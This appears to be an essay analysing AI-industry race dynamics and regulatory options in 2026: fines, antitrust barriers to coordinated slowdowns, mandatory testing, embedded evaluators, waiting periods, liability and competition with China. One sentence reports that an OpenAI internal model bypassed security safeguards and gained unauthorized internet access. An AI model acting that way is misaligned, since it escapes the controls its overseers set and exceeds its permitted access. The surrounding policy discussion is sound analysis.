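A fine of 3 is enough if regulators catch more than two-thirds of fast companies. If they catch only half, the fine has to be above 4. Companies use their best models internally before they release them, so regulators who look only at released models would miss a lot.

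Real fines are small by comparison. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can be fined 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or about $2 billion for Anthropic.

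Neither law penalises speed itself. Even if the European fine applied to releasing a model a month too early, paying it could be much cheaper than waiting. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, or nearly 14 per cent a month. If waiting a month set that growth back by a month, the company would lose about 12 per cent of a year's revenue, or $8 billion. A single delay probably costs less, because customers can keep using the old model.

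### A competitor outside the rule

Suppose the fine applies to the first company but not the second. The second goes fast, because it earns 8 instead of 6 if the first is careful and 4 instead of 2 if the first is fast. The first is still careful, because it earns 2 that way and only 1 if it goes fast and pays the fine. With no rule, each company would have earned 4, so the rule halves the first company's earnings and doubles the second's. The first company then has good reason to campaign for repeal, and to expect support from legislators who want their country to lead.

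Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that companies set their own speed limits, with an exception if keeping to the limit would make a company fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception protects the careful company, but in the game it means that one competitor outside the rule sends everyone back to 4.

The uncovered competitor could also be American, such as a start-up too small for the law to cover. This is a smaller problem than a Chinese competitor, because a start-up that caught up with the leaders would become large enough for the law to apply, while a Chinese company would still be outside American law.

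### What companies did without a rule

Autumn 2026 was a fair test of how far companies will slow down without a law, because several of their leaders said publicly that they wanted to.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each leading company would let in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He committed Anthropic only to the first step and warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging, and will require government support".

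Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, recounts that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. David Sacks replied that the companies were already free to slow down. He was right that each could slow down on its own, but they had no way to bind one another to do so. In the game without a fine, each company is also free to be careful, but both go fast because neither can stop the other from taking its customers.

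On 29 September the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta) joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop or release models, so the accord barely changed what a company gains from moving fast.

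Amodei, who signed the accord, and Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, disagreed about whether it settled the matter. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. OpenAI launched a range of more autonomous products the same day.

Some companies made concessions. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Altman also said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. In November, Anthropic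 added several measures to its six-week training delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that these include a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's misuse filters improve, and the transfer of more than 100 further staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

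| | Obstacle named | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Legal limits on coordination, and authoritarian states that might build powerful AI first | Delayed training, paused some releases, moved staff to safety work |
| OpenAI | The competitive cost of pausing | Delayed training, shelved a model, put off its listing |
| Google DeepMind | Competitors that would not pause too (Hassabis at Davos) | Supported the September essay in public |
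| The White House | None, since companies were already free to slow down | Signed an accord without legal duties |

Musk and Hassabis gave their support, which required nothing of them. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for its Gemini model's leap in ability. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that slowed down, had also had the most public trouble, Anthropic with its critics and OpenAI with its models. Their delays may owe more to that pressure than to hope that others would follow.

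### The November proposals

On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for a law with five parts, which Parekh sets out:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed private testers would examine models, with power to block both release and internal training.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do in large banks.
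- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Later that day, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also defend competition, saying it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that they named no outside verifier or government overseer. Without one, a company would have to take its rivals' word that they had stopped.

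Their limits need a shared measure, and a week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. OpenAI's loss on its own test was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki proposed that companies commit not to cross a given level until they could monitor their models well enough.

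Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but doubted that loss alone would be enough. Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of abilities. A limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. Each company also tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI cannot be compared with a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic.

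The objection about reinforcement learning is the most damaging, because a company could obey the limit and keep racing. The problem of private tests is easier to solve, since an outside evaluator could run every company's models on the same hidden text. As the companies' measurements improve, though, their leaders increasingly have to agree on the limits themselves, which poses a legal problem.

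### Why companies may not simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal almost automatically, and customers harmed by one can sue for three times their losses. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for six months, their customers would be left with older products, perhaps at higher prices. A court might treat a safety pause differently, but the companies would take a large risk by relying on that.

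Precedent offers little support for an agreement among AI companies to slow down for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a national engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court held that nobody may defend an agreement under the Sherman Act by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. White House approval would not help much either. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Court held that companies gain no immunity when officials merely know of their agreement and tacitly approve it.

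There are good reasons to be this strict about companies agreeing to slow down together. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls, which exposed the public to more pollution. The companies settled the case by promising not to make such agreements.

Congress could exempt agreements about AI safety from antitrust law, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The two companies in the game could then sign a contract under which a company that goes fast pays the other 3. If only one goes fast, its 8 falls to 5 and the careful company's 2 rises to 5. If both go fast, the payments cancel and each earns 4. Being careful is then each company's best choice whatever the other does, and no regulator is needed. Today a court would refuse to enforce such a contract if it found the agreement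 illegal.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is understandable, because companies that may lawfully agree to slow down could also use the agreement to keep prices high and newcomers out. In the game, companies could earn 6 each either by avoiding accidents or by no longer undercutting each other, so the payoffs can't be used to distinguish the two motives.

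American cigarette companies made a similar request in 1969. They offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress exempted them from antitrust law, since a company that stopped alone would have lost customers to the others. Congress instead banned the advertisements, starting in January 1971. The industry's advertising spending fell by about 30 per cent that year, while cigarette sales kept rising. The ban let the companies stop together and also deprived newcomers of an obvious way to introduce a brand.

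A law that binds every company seems better than an antitrust exemption, because an exemption lets the companies that sign an agreement choose its terms, and those that refuse can still go fast. Meta might well refuse, since Zuckerberg argued in August for going faster. Companies don't need an exemption to ask for a law together, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that joint lobbying does not violate the Sherman Act. An exemption is still useful for narrower purposes, such as letting companies warn one another about a dangerous capability before any law requires it.

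### Testing, evaluators and waiting periods

Mandatory testing removes the advantage of skipping tests. If one company spends six weeks testing a model and its rival spends two, the rival gains four weeks. If the law makes both spend six, neither gains time. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed independent tests for every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. Amodei compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft.

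Boeing hurried its 737 MAX into service because Airbus was already selling a more efficient rival, and the aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate in the same way, because the companies employ so many of the people who understand the models. Amodei's June proposal would allow private testers if the government authorized and inspected them. How strict those testers were would depend largely on who chose and paid them, since a developer that could pick its own tester would have reason to pick a lenient one.

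The laws now in force require much less than testing. Amodei describes three state laws that Anthropic supported, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. These laws may help regulators learn what to test for, but a developer can comply and still release a model too early.

Embedded evaluators change what companies can learn about one another. A company can match its rivals' restraint only if it can believe they are holding back, so the evaluators' value depends on what they can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That motive was reasonable, but the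 redactions left rivals less able to check Anthropic's pace. METR was at least able to disclose that the redactions had happened. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could see the full evidence and tell the other companies only whether each one had kept to the rules.

Amodei models the evaluators on bank supervisors, but Karpf objects that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fraction of what their neighbours at Anthropic do, he expects them to apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before its collapse.

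Government backing does not guarantee that problems get fixed either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. The supervisors had found many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them. Embedded evaluators would need the backing of someone with the power to stop a training run.

A waiting period on self-improvement makes a small lead less valuable because a company cannot immediately use its newest model to pull further ahead. Nolan reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is trying 14 days. During the wait, a company can still use the new model for safety research.

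A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If the law applied only to models at least 10 per cent better than the last, five successive improvements of 9 per cent would make a model 54 per cent better without a wait. Regulators would therefore have to measure progress from the last model subject to the wait.

Inspectors would also have to know what a company uses its models for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Inspectors could check the use of compute fairly easily from records. It is harder to determine whether a model is helping with safety research or with capabilities, because a better training method often serves both.

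### Liability and government contracts

Liability makes a company count harm to other people as a cost of its own. Suppose releasing a model a month early adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $50 billion. The expected cost is $50 million, and a company that would have to pay for the disaster has that much more reason to wait.

Liability works less well for the largest dangers, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. At its listing price, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, so it could pay at most 15 per cent of the cost of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Congress faced this problem when it opened nuclear power to private companies. Insurers would not cover a major accident, and in 1957 Congress capped the companies' liability. The cap, now about $16 billion, helped create the industry by leaving part of the risk with the public.

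Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed AI regulation. Both think liability alone cannot ensure safety. Combining regulation with liability makes sense because tests can prevent disasters too large for anyone to pay for, and the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to do more than pass the tests.

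Government purchasing can undo the effect of these rules if agencies punish a company for restraint. In the game with a fine of 3, a careful company earns 6 and a fast one earns 5 if the other company is careful. If the government also takes 2 from companies that hold back, a careful company earns only 4, so going fast earns more again. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use a model, not how fast the company developed it. But a company thinking of delaying a model that the Pentagon wanted would surely remember that the supply-chain designation had cost Anthropic billions.

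A fair rule would let an agency choose another supplier but stop it from attacking the rejected company's private business. It could require evidence of a real threat before an agency labeled a company a security risk, and forbid the agency from ordering contractors to stop dealing with that company outside their government work. Judge Lin ruled roughly this way in August, but the appeals court gave the Pentagon more discretion in September, so only Congress can make the rule reliable. Preferring suppliers that pass independent tests would also help, but only a little, because federal orders are a small part of the big AI companies' revenue.

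### One responsible agency, and open lobbying

Several agencies could administer these rules, but one that also buys AI would have a conflict of interest. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed nuclear power, and critics accused it of neglecting safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

A lead agency for AI should likewise have no programme of its own that depends on rapid progress. It would need the power to see unreleased models and to stop a training run, and other agencies could lend it their experts. A single lead agency would also make it harder for a company to shop around for the most lenient office. But the industry would then have to win over only one regulator, which is a good reason to let states keep their own laws. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law "should primarily be a floor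 rather than a ceiling". By contrast, the White House framework summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies. Congress has not enacted it.

The agency would also need protection from the companies' influence in Congress. American companies already report each quarter how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not which side they took or what they told legislators. A law could require them to publish their position and any evidence they offered about foreign competitors. Legislators could then compare a company's past warnings about China with what Chinese developers later did, which would help them judge how likely the company is to warn when there is no danger.

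### Would the race move abroad?

The main objection to all these rules is that they would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. How much that matters depends on the size of the American lead and how fast China is catching up.

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. How fast the Chinese developers are catching up is much less certain. They were closing the gap fast enough up to early 2025, on the measure that Abiri cites, to draw level by the middle of that year, but if Amodei is right they still had not by November 2026. AI progress at Anthropic sped up in that time, so Chinese developers must have sped up too to stay that close. Alibaba's claim to have beaten a recent Claude model on coding tests suggests that the gap is smaller in some skills. Chinese developers are most likely keeping pace, with some chance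 that they are gaining.

Suppose a new generation of models takes six months, and a waiting period adds its full length to each generation. A 60-day wait would then slow the American pace to 75 per cent of what it was, and a 90-day wait would slow it to 67 per cent. The table shows how many months a lead of 6 to 12 months would last.

| Waiting period | China keeps to the old American pace | China goes 25 per cent faster than that |
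|---|---|---|
| None | The lead lasts | 24 to 48 |
| 14 days | 83 to 166 | 19 to 37 |
| 60 days | 24 to 48 | 12 to 24 |
| 90 days | 18 to 36 | 10 to 21 |

If Chinese companies are only keeping pace, the United States could impose a 60-day wait for at least two years before losing its lead. If they are already gaining, the same wait would halve the time before the lead disappears. These figures probably overstate how much the wait would erode the lead, because researchers can keep using older models in the meantime. Chinese developers also learn from American models and methods, so they would slow somewhat if American companies did.

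A law that covers every American company can use more of this lead than any one company can by pausing alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first.

Export controls could extend the US lead by slowing China, which is why Amodei pairs them with domestic rules. Mowshowitz lists three chip-export bills that Amodei supports. But a trade war over chips would make a later agreement with Beijing harder, and Chinese companies are already training models on their own chips.

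A second version of the objection is that American companies would move abroad. There is little sign of this so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed in California since SB 53 came into force, although that law mainly requires disclosure and so gives them little reason to leave. A stricter law would give them more reason, but data centres take years to build, and a company that moved would still have to meet American rules to sell to American customers. Regulators could test foreign models sold in the United States on the same terms as American ones, but they could do much less about Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

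A government could limit the damage by writing into the law that the waiting period shrinks if the best Chinese models come within, say, three months of the American ones. Companies would then gain from exaggerating how good Chinese models are, so the agency that tests American models should measure the gap itself. It could start with the Chinese models that are free to download.
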